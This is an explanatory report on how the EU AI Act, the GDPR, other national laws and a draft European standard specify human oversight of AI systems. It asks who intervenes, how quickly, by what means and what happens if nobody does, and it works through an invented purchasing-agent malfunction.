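# Who intervenes, and how quickly: how laws and standards specify human oversight of AI systems

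## What human oversight is, and what a rule about it has to specify

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it is in use and can correct, override or stop it. Examples include a radiologist who checks what a scan-reading program has marked and an operator who watches warehouse robots on a screen and can halt them. Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere require oversight for some systems, and companies promise it for many others. The usual reason is that testing before release will not catch every error, so someone has to be there when the others appear.

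Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person (a human being, not a company), typically one with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also note that people who propose oversight as a safeguard typically don't specify what it should entail. Rules often leave this open too. A lawmaker can require human oversight without specifying who must step in or how soon.

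### What an overseer does

An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to monitor a system and intervene. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body DIN's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, uses the term "designated person" for the same role.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle. The overseer watches the system, judges whether something it has done poses a risk, decides how to respond, acts, and then watches the effect. Their example is a hospital tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist compares the mark with the image, concludes that the tool is wrong and that the mistake endangers the patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the tool over a longer period for patterns of false alarms and misses, and a clinical lead can suspend its use for certain conditions. All three oversee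 the tool, but only the radiologist can act in time for the patient whose scan is on the screen. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats real-time oversight as the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and what would reduce it), self-control (the ability to stay attentive and carry out their decisions) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). An observer with no controls lacks causal power, and so does an overseer whose stop button is broken. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, can undermine even an overseer who has every control they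 need.

These conditions describe the person overseeing the system, and a rule can secure some of them more easily than others. It can require a working stop button and a training course. It can't do much about what the overseer wants on a night shift, but it can at least ensure that someone is awake and knows that oversight is their job.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system act and can step in.

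*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a person in the loop as a gate, because nothing comes out of the process without them, and a person on the loop as a switch, because the process runs by itself but they can divert or halt it. The paper points to two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the operator is away and doesn't respond, the action waits at level five but goes ahead at level six.

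The same person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrules it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too quickly for the driver to correct, so people can influence it only through settings chosen beforehand, such as how sensitive the trigger is. Baum and Laux count setting these limits in advance and periodically reviewing logs as ways of being on the loop, although neither can correct a decision while the system is making it.

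An approval step is often no stronger a protection than on-the-loop oversight, because a person who approves everything without looking has not overseen anything. Baum and Laux go further and argue that only on-the-loop supervision is oversight, since someone who must act for the process to run is part of that process rather than outside it. Many rules and company policies count approval steps as oversight too. This looser usage does little harm as long as nobody takes an approval step as proof that someone exercised judgement.

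AI agents make oversight harder from both positions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions through software tools, often without approval of each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. If an agent requests approval as it goes, users approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If it doesn't, users are left watching steps that go by too fast to follow. The harms they list include unauthorised financial transactions.

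*Humanwashing* (2026) argues more bluntly that describing a human as "in", "on" or next to the loop tells a reader very little about what control anyone has. This seems mostly right. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful for showing what happens by default, but they don't show whether anyone is present.

### Making oversight possible and exercising it

An AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, and the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, presents the two definitions together. A company that builds a system and puts it into service for its own use is both provider and deployer. Someone who uses a system only for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

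Lawmakers can therefore impose two duties. The first, which falls mainly on the provider, is to make oversight possible by designing the system so that a person can see what it is doing and stop it. The second, which falls on the deployer, is to exercise oversight by assigning someone to monitor the system, training them and telling them when to act. The AI Act imposes both duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those in the categories subject to its strictest product duties, such as hiring, credit or medical devices. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

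Neither duty can replace the other. A provider's stop button does not help if the deployer has nobody on shift to press it, and staff who monitor a system around the clock cannot intervene if their screens give them no controls. The two duties also constrain each other. For example, a deployer cannot honestly promise to react within four minutes if the provider built the system to send its first alert after ten.

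### Four questions

A rule on human oversight has to specify four things before anyone can check whether an organisation complies: who intervenes, how quickly, by what means, and what happens if nobody does. Each can be answered vaguely or in a way that can be checked. The examples in this table are invented, but the wording in the middle column is similar to that of real company policies.

| Question | Vague answer | Checkable answer |
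|---|---|---|
| Who intervenes? | "Appropriate persons" | "The duty officer, and the duty manager if the duty officer does not answer" |
| How quickly? | "In a timely manner" | "Within four minutes of the first alert" |
| By what means? | "Suitable tools" | "A control that blocks every further action by the system" |
| What happens if nobody does? | No answer | "The system suspends itself after four minutes without a response" |

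A rule has to specify **who** oversees the system, either by name or by a post that somebody holds at every hour when the system runs. It also has to include escalation, which means passing an alert to another person when the first does not answer or lacks the authority to act. Adding people is not enough on its own. When Gaube and colleagues used a hiring system to test a template for documenting oversight, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

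An overseer can prevent harm only if the response time is shorter than the time to harm. Response time runs from the first sign of a problem until an intervention takes effect, including any time an alert goes unread. Time to harm runs from the same first sign until the damage is unacceptable or irreversible. A requirement to act "promptly" doesn't establish which is shorter. A rule also needs to state when the response time starts, because an intervention four minutes after the first alert may come much later than one four minutes after the first sign. The draft standard that DIN published has a clause headed "Reaction timeframe".

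**By what means.** An intervention is any act by an overseer that changes what the system does: disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, taking over, or stopping the system. The right one depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot working next to a person might need a stop button or manual controls, while a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to let the overseer overwrite or ignore the ranking and report the problem to the provider. Reversal is the hardest because someone outside the organisation often has to cooperate, such as a bank that has already moved the money.

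The **fallback** is what the system does when no overseer responds in time. Ideally, it brings the system to a safe state, a condition in which it causes no further unacceptable harm. Switching off is not always safe, because a car that cuts its engine in the fast lane puts its passengers in more danger. If no fallback is planned, a system with a human in the loop holds the action until a human approves it, and a system with a human on the loop carries on.

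An answer is checkable if an outsider could run a drill at a time of their choosing and come back with a yes or a no. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They worry particularly about after-the-fact audits, when an organisation can defend almost any arrangement as the best one available. The EDPS makes a related point about organisations that assume their overseers have the authority to decide, a working way to override the system and a clear idea of what to do. If these assumptions are false, that can go unnoticed until an overseer has to intervene.

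Vague wording can be reasonable, however, because one law may cover autonomous vehicles, hiring and credit scoring. Langer and colleagues note that the first calls for sustained vigilance, while the others may call for training in ethical reasoning. A four-minute limit in such a law would be pointless for a loan decision that takes a week and far too slow for a car. So a general law can reasonably leave the time limit open, provided that someone else is required to set and record it. That might be the provider, the deployer or the drafters of a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

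A checkable answer can still be a bad one. An auditor can easily verify that there is a stop button, but not from that alone whether anyone will press it. "The duty officer will intervene within four minutes" is a much better answer, but it is still useless if the damage is done within two minutes.

### An invented example: the purchasing agent at 2 a.m.

In this hypothetical case, a company (the deployer) buys an AI agent from a software firm (the provider) to order supplies. The agent checks stock, chooses a supplier and places orders through the company's purchasing system. At 2 a.m. it starts placing duplicate orders of 500 euros each, one every 20 seconds, or 1,500 euros a minute. The company has "human oversight" on paper, because its policy is that appropriate staff monitor the agent and intervene where necessary.

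Ordinary purchasing is not one of the AI Act's high-risk categories, so the Act's oversight duties would probably not apply to this company. The case is useful because it is simple. The loss is in euros and grows at a steady rate, and nobody would dispute that the orders are a mistake.

"Appropriate staff" might mean the purchasing manager, who is asleep, or the night IT desk, which is on duty but may have no authority to suspend purchasing. Because the policy doesn't specify which of them must intervene, neither is obliged to respond.

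The policy does not specify how quickly someone must intervene. The first sign of the problem is arguably the first duplicate order, which is in the purchasing system's records even if nobody looks at it before morning. The time to harm depends on how large a loss the company is prepared to accept and when its suppliers will no longer cancel orders, neither of which the company has worked out.

A rule has to specify how a person can intervene. If the agent has a stop button, somebody still has to know whether it blocks orders already in the queue, and whether the person who receives the alert has a login that lets them press it. Stopping the agent does not cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted, so someone will have to cancel those one by one.

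The company approved the agent when it bought it but does not approve each order, so its staff are on the loop at best. If nobody responds to an alert, the agent keeps placing an order every 20 seconds, because neither the provider nor the company has set a spending limit or told it to pause in that case.

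## What AI laws require

If the purchasing agent had been ranking job applicants instead of ordering supplies, the EU AI Act would impose oversight duties on both the software firm and its customer from December 2027. Most of those duties are in Article 14, for the provider (the software firm), and Article 26, for the deployer (the customer).

Both articles are fairly specific about what an overseer must be able to do, but neither sets a time limit for doing it.

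### Article 14: what the provider has to build

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". If a system runs all night, its provider can't assume that oversight happens only in office hours. But the paragraph is about what the design makes possible, so it doesn't by itself require anyone to be awake. The overseers must be "natural persons", which rules out using a second AI system as the only overseer but doesn't specify which person or job.

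Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. This aim arguably implies a time limit. If a stop control takes ten minutes to work and the damage is done in two, nobody using it could prevent that damage, so it is hard to say that people can effectively oversee the system. A regulator could make this argument without a specific time limit in the law, but it would have to establish both times itself, since Article 14 doesn't require the provider to state either. The provider could also reply that a late stop still protects whoever would have been harmed next.

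How strict the "effectively" requirement is will depend on how regulators test for it. Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works in practice. The ten-minute stop control would pass a checklist that only covered whether a control exists, but it would fail an experiment in which overseers had to catch a real fault in time.

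Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(3) alone would therefore let a provider leave much of the oversight to the deployer, as long as the provider has identified what the deployer should do. More autonomous systems need stronger measures, so selling an AI agent with the same controls as a tool that only makes recommendations should count as evidence that the provider has not complied.

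The most detailed provision is Article 14(4), which lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure

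The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list. Some qualification is reasonable, because a tool that scores one loan application each time a clerk presses a key has no ongoing process to stop, and the clerk can ignore the score. But a provider could also use the phrase to argue that a stop control would be disproportionate even where an overseer might badly need one.

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to do these things. An overseer who watches a system go wrong and does nothing has not breached it, and neither has the provider, if the controls worked. Using the power to "reverse the output" also may not undo the output's effects. An overseer can change a rejection to an acceptance in the hiring system, but the applicant may have taken another job by then.

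The stop procedure has to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", so a provider can't just cut the power if doing so would be dangerous. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what one is for each system. It also doesn't limit how long the halt may take. The safe-state requirement covers what happens after somebody presses the stop button, and nothing in Article 14(1) to (4) specifies what the system must do if nobody presses it.

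### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is much stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database). A deployer may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

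This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that specifies how many people must be involved, and the only one that provides a fallback, which is that the deployer can't act on a match nobody has checked. In Baum and Laux's terms, the two reviewers are a gate. The paragraph sets no deadline for the check. The person whose face the system matched doesn't need one, because the deployer can't act on the match in the meantime, but a delay could matter a great deal to someone else, such as a missing child whom the police are trying to find.

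The law is less clear about how independent the two checks must be. Recital 73 allows the two reviewers to come from different organisations, and one of them can be the person operating the system. "Separately" presumably rules out a single joint signature, but it doesn't obviously stop the second reviewer from seeing the first one's conclusion before looking at the images, and then simply agreeing.

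The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border forces are among the most obvious users of these systems. When they use one, a false match can lead to an arrest. A police force can't exempt itself, however, because the exception depends on the law.

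### What recital 73 adds

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They don't create duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Two ideas in Recital 73 go further than Article 14.

The Act says that high-risk systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". Its main oversight provisions come no closer than this to discussing when an overseer should act. The wording leaves the decision to the overseer but suggests that the provider should help. For example, an alert might show that something looks unusual and how long remains before the system sends out its rejections.

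The other concerns what happens when nobody is watching. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". For example, a spending limit of 5,000 euros a night would have stopped the purchasing agent after ten duplicate orders, about three minutes in, even though no one was awake to intervene.

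A limit of this kind isn't quite a fallback, because it applies whether or not an overseer responds, but it would serve much of the same purpose. Article 14 itself doesn't mention built-in constraints, and the recital calls for them only "where appropriate". A regulator could cite the recital to argue that a system without such limits can't be effectively overseen, but could not fine a provider for breaching it.

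### Article 26: whom the deployer has to assign

Article 26(2) is the Act's fullest provision on who intervenes. Under the European Commission's text, the people a deployer assigns must have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". "Authority" may be the most useful word in the provision. A night IT desk that must call a manager before suspending a hiring tool arguably lacks that authority, however well the company has trained its staff.

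A deployer that assigns nobody to oversee the system is clearly in breach. But the paragraph doesn't require the deployer to name an individual or a post, cover every hour when the system runs, appoint a substitute or arrange escalation. A careful deployer would do these things anyway. A regulator might say that an overseer with no substitute lacks the necessary support, but the text is unclear on this point.

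IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies try to meet the duty by pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it is enough. A chart may show that a company has a head of recruitment, but not whether she has had any training on the hiring tool or whether anyone can reach her on Sunday. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from Poland, argues more generally that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI systems.

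A response time could become binding in one way, through the provider's instructions. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use a system in accordance with its instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. If the provider writes that an overseer must respond to an alert within five minutes, a deployer that can't do so is not following the instructions. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its staff when implementing the provider's measures, so it could choose its own shifts, but it would probably still have to meet the five-minute limit.

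Providers have little reason to specify a short response time in the instructions, because doing so makes a product more expensive to run and harder to sell, and leaving it out has no consequences for them until something goes wrong.

### Suspending use

Article 26(5) requires deployers to intervene if they have reason to consider that a system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions. They "shall suspend the use of that system" and must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

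A deployer must inform the others "without undue delay", but the duty to suspend comes later in the sentence and has no time phrase of its own. Reading this as permission to suspend slowly would be odd, and a court probably wouldn't do so. Still, this was the natural place to set a deadline for intervening, and the drafters set deadlines only for notifying people.

The duty also starts late, because it applies once the deployer has reason to consider that there is a risk, which may be long after the first sign of a problem. If a hiring tool starts rejecting every applicant over fifty on Friday evening and nobody looks at the results until Monday, the deployer may well have no reason to suspect anything until then. The deployer's general duty to monitor the system could fill this gap, but Article 26(5) bases monitoring on the provider's instructions and doesn't say how often anyone has to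 look. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

Suspension is also a broad remedy, because the organisation stops using the system. That makes sense when the system is unsafe in general, but it doesn't help much with a single bad output. The overseer's powers under Article 14(4) are better suited to that.

Article 26 sets a time limit in hours only in Article 26(10), which covers police who use a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. This requirement doesn't apply to the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately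 and delete the personal data linked to it. The 48 hours is a deadline for requesting authorisation, although the Commission's non-binding summary describes it as a deadline for obtaining it. The article doesn't specify what happens if the authority takes a week to reply.

Despite these gaps, Article 26(10) shows that EU legislators can write an oversight rule that specifies a decision-maker, a deadline and a consequence. They did so for a narrow use in which a judge or official decides and a two-day wait is tolerable.

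### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation, such as medical devices. The legislators mainly cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

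The regulation changes which systems Articles 14 and 26 will cover, but it doesn't amend the text of either article. Some of these changes are significant.

The most important exception is for older systems. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's recitals, the exception applies by type and model, so selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the companies that buy those copies would have no duty under Article 26(2) either. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030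 in any case.

This exemption may soon cover fewer systems, since AI providers update their products often. But that depends largely on which updates count as significant, and a provider that wants to stay exempt has a reason to avoid redesigning its controls.

The regulation also moves AI in machinery, which would include many warehouse robots, out of the direct scope of Articles 14 and 26. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that match certain provisions of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. So a robot's manufacturer will presumably have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act will not require the warehouse to assign anyone to do it unless the robot's software also falls under Annex III. Workplace safety law may require this, though it has different aims.

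For other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit certain requirements because existing product law gives equivalent protection. The provisions it can limit include Article 14 but not Article 26.

The Act also no longer requires providers and deployers to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. Instead, all of them must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26(2) still sets a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems. A system like the purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so the weaker duty may be the only one the Act imposes for training the people who watch it.

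### What the final text fixed

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, analysed the Commission's original proposal by asking who is to oversee what, and when. She described its oversight requirement as the first general and sharply worded one for AI in European law, but found gaps in it and warned against trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight.

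The final text adds most detail on who carries out oversight. Article 26(2), which had no equivalent in the proposal, requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support. The proposal had left deployers to organise their own resources. The two people who check a biometric match must now verify it separately and have competence, training and authority.

The requirements on when to intervene changed much less. Oversight must still be possible while the system is in use, with no set response time, although deployers must now report risks without undue delay. Enqvist's concern about providers also mostly still applies. Deployers have more duties than before, but the provider decides which measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer, and the deployer monitors the system using the provider's instructions. If the provider misjudges how quickly harm can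 happen, a deployer who follows every instruction may still intervene too late.

The proposal for the EU AI Act already listed five capabilities, including the stop button, although *EU AI Act human oversight*, a page on a compliance vendor's website, treats the five in Article 14(4) of the final text as a sign of how much less detailed the proposal was. Legislators added the requirement that the stop button halt the system in a safe state.

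### Data protection law: asking for a human afterwards

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, also requires human intervention in some automated decisions, as Andrews points out in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

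The affected person starts this process, which is an advantage over relying on an overseer to notice a problem. Someone who has been refused a loan knows about the refusal, even if nobody at the bank has looked at the file. Article 12 of the GDPR gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about their request, which it can extend by two months where necessary. That is tolerable for many loan applications but too slow to help when a system does its damage in minutes. Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision in the meantime, so the refusal stands if nobody at the bank responds.

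Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every output. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token approval is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a human at the end of the process therefore doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22.

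The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a similar idea. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

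At the same time, the UK relaxed its general restriction on automated decisions, which now applies mainly to those using sensitive data such as health records. For other significant decisions, organisations must provide safeguards that include human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. A standard of "meaningful" human involvement is better than one that a signature alone could meet, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful" by anything an inspector could easily measure, such as how long a reviewer spends on each case or how often they disagree with the system.

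### South Korea, China and two US states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk category. Article 34 requires the businesses responsible for these systems to ensure human management and supervision of them, and also imposes duties on risk management, explanation and user protection. The Act itself doesn't set a response time or list the supervisor's powers. A draft of its enforcement decree, published in 2025, would have required businesses to publish the name and contact details of the person supervising the system. Outsiders could easily check that these details were published, but this wouldn't tell them whether the person was on duty.

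In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on a much narrower problem, AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. The draft contained one of the clearest intervention duties in any AI law. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a person at the provider had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Because the draft named a specific trigger, providers didn't have to decide what counts as a risk. It didn't specify how quickly the person had to take over or what the chatbot should do in the meantime, which matter greatly when a user may be in danger. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and may differ from the draft on the human takeover, since staffing it at every hour is expensive.

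Montana removed such a duty from a bill before enacting it. The state's 2025 Right to Compute Act covers critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, that AI controls wholly or partly. The bill as introduced required deployers to have a fallback mechanism and to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A deployer should probably include a shutdown procedure in that policy, but the Act does not explicitly require one.

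Colorado's 2024 AI Act was closer to the GDPR. If an AI system contributed to an adverse decision about, for instance, a job, a loan or housing, the consumer could appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. The Act set no deadline for the review. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, and continued to debate replacing it, so it is not a good guide to what companies must do today.

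### Comparing the laws

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way of comparing countries. It scores all of a country's official AI instruments together, from statutes to voluntary guidance, on a series of criteria, and ties each score to the provision that supports it. The comparison covers seven countries and the EU.

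The paper argues that when an AI system contributes to an important decision, the responsible institution must specify who reviews the output and who can override it. It also notes that existing policies often don't directly address authority, monitoring and intervention for AI agents. Its broad criteria concern serious risks, the capacity of institutions, coverage of the AI lifecycle and protection for affected people. Response time isn't one of them, so a country that set a deadline would get credit for it only as part of another criterion.

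The framework scores a policy's written provisions, not how well anyone enforces them. The following table also covers only the provisions themselves. A decree, a standard or a provider's instructions may be more specific.

| Provision | Who intervenes? | How quickly? | By what means? | What happens if nobody does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | People to whom oversight is assigned | No limit | Disregard, override, reverse, intervene or stop in a safe state | Not specified |
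| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two competent, trained and authorised people | No limit | Separate verification of a biometric match | The deployer can't act on the match |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competent, trained and authorised people with support | No limit | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | "Without undue delay" for reporting a risk; no limit for suspension | Suspending use | Not specified |
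| EU AI Act, Article 26(10) | A court or administrative authority | Police must request authorisation within 48 hours | Refusal, which ends the search | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, recital 73 (not binding) | Competent, trained and authorised people | Help with deciding when to intervene | Intervening or stopping | Built-in constraints still apply |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation responsible | One month to report back, extendable by two (Article 12) | Human intervention after a request | The decision stands |
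| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Someone at the organisation responsible | No limit in these articles | Human intervention after a request | The decision stands |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | A human supervisor | No limit | "Management and supervision" | Not specified |
| China, December 2025 draft | A person at the provider | After an explicit mention of suicide or self-harm; no limit in minutes | Taking over the conversation | Not specified |
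| Montana, 2025 Act as enacted | Not specified | No limit | A risk management policy | Not specified |
| Colorado, 2024 text | A human reviewer, if technically feasible | No limit | Review on appeal | The decision stands |

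## What technical standards and official guidance add

The AI Act's drafters expected others to fill in much of what Article 14 leaves open. The Act works through the EU's product safety system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management for AI providers. Under this system, which the EU also uses for toys and lifts, legislators set broad requirements, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write technical standards on how to meet them.

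There are practical reasons for this. Legislators can't amend a regulation every time engineers find a better way to alert an overseer, and few of them know how long a nurse takes to answer an alarm. In its formal request for the AI standards, the European Commission says they also help companies, especially small ones, to compete on equal terms and indirectly lower costs for consumers. It describes them as "technology-neutral and performance-based", meaning they set a result and leave the method open. A response time is such a result, so this description doesn't rule out a standard that sets one in minutes.

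Following a standard is voluntary, but a system that follows a harmonised one is presumed to conform, so the regulator has to show that it doesn't meet the legal requirement. The presumption depends on citation of the standard in the Official Journal, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. For oversight, that requirement is Article 14, so an employer that buys a hiring tool built to the standard still has to show by other means that it has assigned competent people under Article 26.

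A vague harmonised standard could be worse than none. If it required only that overseers be able to respond "promptly", a provider could copy the word into its instructions, claim the presumption of conformity, and leave the regulator to prove that the stop control was too slow.

### The draft European standard on oversight

CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee first covered human oversight, logging and transparency in a single draft, which it had sent to the Commission by February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee then split the draft into parts. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, shows that by 11 March a separate Part 3 covered oversight and transparency. By late May, Part 1 covered only logging, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*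 (2026) shows. The version of Part 3 that DIN published on 7 August, prEN 18229-3, covers only human oversight. Companies whose compliance plans still refer to EN 18229-1 for oversight therefore need to consult Part 3 instead.

The draft is not public in the way that a law is. DIN sells it for 105.20 euros or more, and BSI, DIN's British counterpart, opened it to people who wanted to comment. Anyone can read the clause headings on DIN's contents page, but they show only which subjects the draft covers, not what it requires.

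Clause 5.2.2, "Reaction timeframe", comes under risk management, directly between a clause on identifying risk scenarios and one on selecting and documenting measures. This order suggests that the provider is meant to describe how the system could go wrong, work out how soon someone would have to react, and then choose a measure that is fast enough. The clause takes up less than a page, too short to set time limits for every high-risk use from exam marking to border control. It most likely requires the provider to determine a timeframe, though a clause of this length could also require the provider only to "consider" one.

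Clause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", apparently covers systems that act too fast for anyone to correct them in the moment, such as a car's emergency braking. A standard should admit that a person can't help in such cases. What matters more is what the provider has to do instead, which might be to limit the system's actions in advance, for example, or make them reversible. The word "technical" is also important, because a lax clause would let providers claim that building in a pause is technically infeasible when it is only expensive.

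In the next clause, "Overload and conflict", overload presumably means that one person has more alerts or systems than they can handle. "Conflict" is less clear and could mean two overseers giving opposite commands, or one overseer whose other duties get in the way. Clause 5.2.6 then covers the review of oversight assignments. Langer and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was unclear how often organisations should re-evaluate their oversight processes. This clause may set an interval or leave it to the provider.

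The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. On the ordinary meaning of these terms, a person checks outputs afterwards, responds to an alert, or watches throughout. The choice greatly affects how much harm the system can do before someone intervenes. With a review at 8 a.m., the company with the faulty purchasing agent would have found 1,080 duplicate orders worth 540,000 euros. An alert that led a duty officer to block the agent within four minutes would have kept the loss to about 6,000 euros. Someone watching continuously might have blocked it even sooner, if they were paying attention at 2 a.m. Retrospective review, which has the most pages in the draft, suits hiring and credit better than it suits the purchasing agent, because a company can often still correct a rejection days later.

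There are also four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They closely follow the powers listed in Article 14(4), although "safe state transition" describes the state the system should reach and doesn't mention a stop button.

Some headings seem to go further than the Act. Clause 5.5.2 covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. For remote biometric identification, clause 5.8.1 covers the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". The Act prohibits a deployer from acting on an unchecked match, but this heading suggests the system itself would have to withhold the match until it is checked. Clause 5.8.3 covers the independence of the two reviewers, which the Act leaves unclear.

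No heading mentions escalation or what the system does when nobody answers an alert. The text may still cover both, and clause 5.4.3, on notifications that the deployer implements, would be a natural place for escalation. But biometric identification is the only use for which the headings clearly indicate a fallback.

According to its scope statement, the draft is mainly for providers, in any sector, but it could still affect deployers through the instructions for use. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, says the earlier combined draft covered what those instructions should contain, including competency requirements for the people the deployer designates. If the final standard also requires providers to state the reaction timeframe in the instructions, deployers such as hospitals and employers would have to meet it too.

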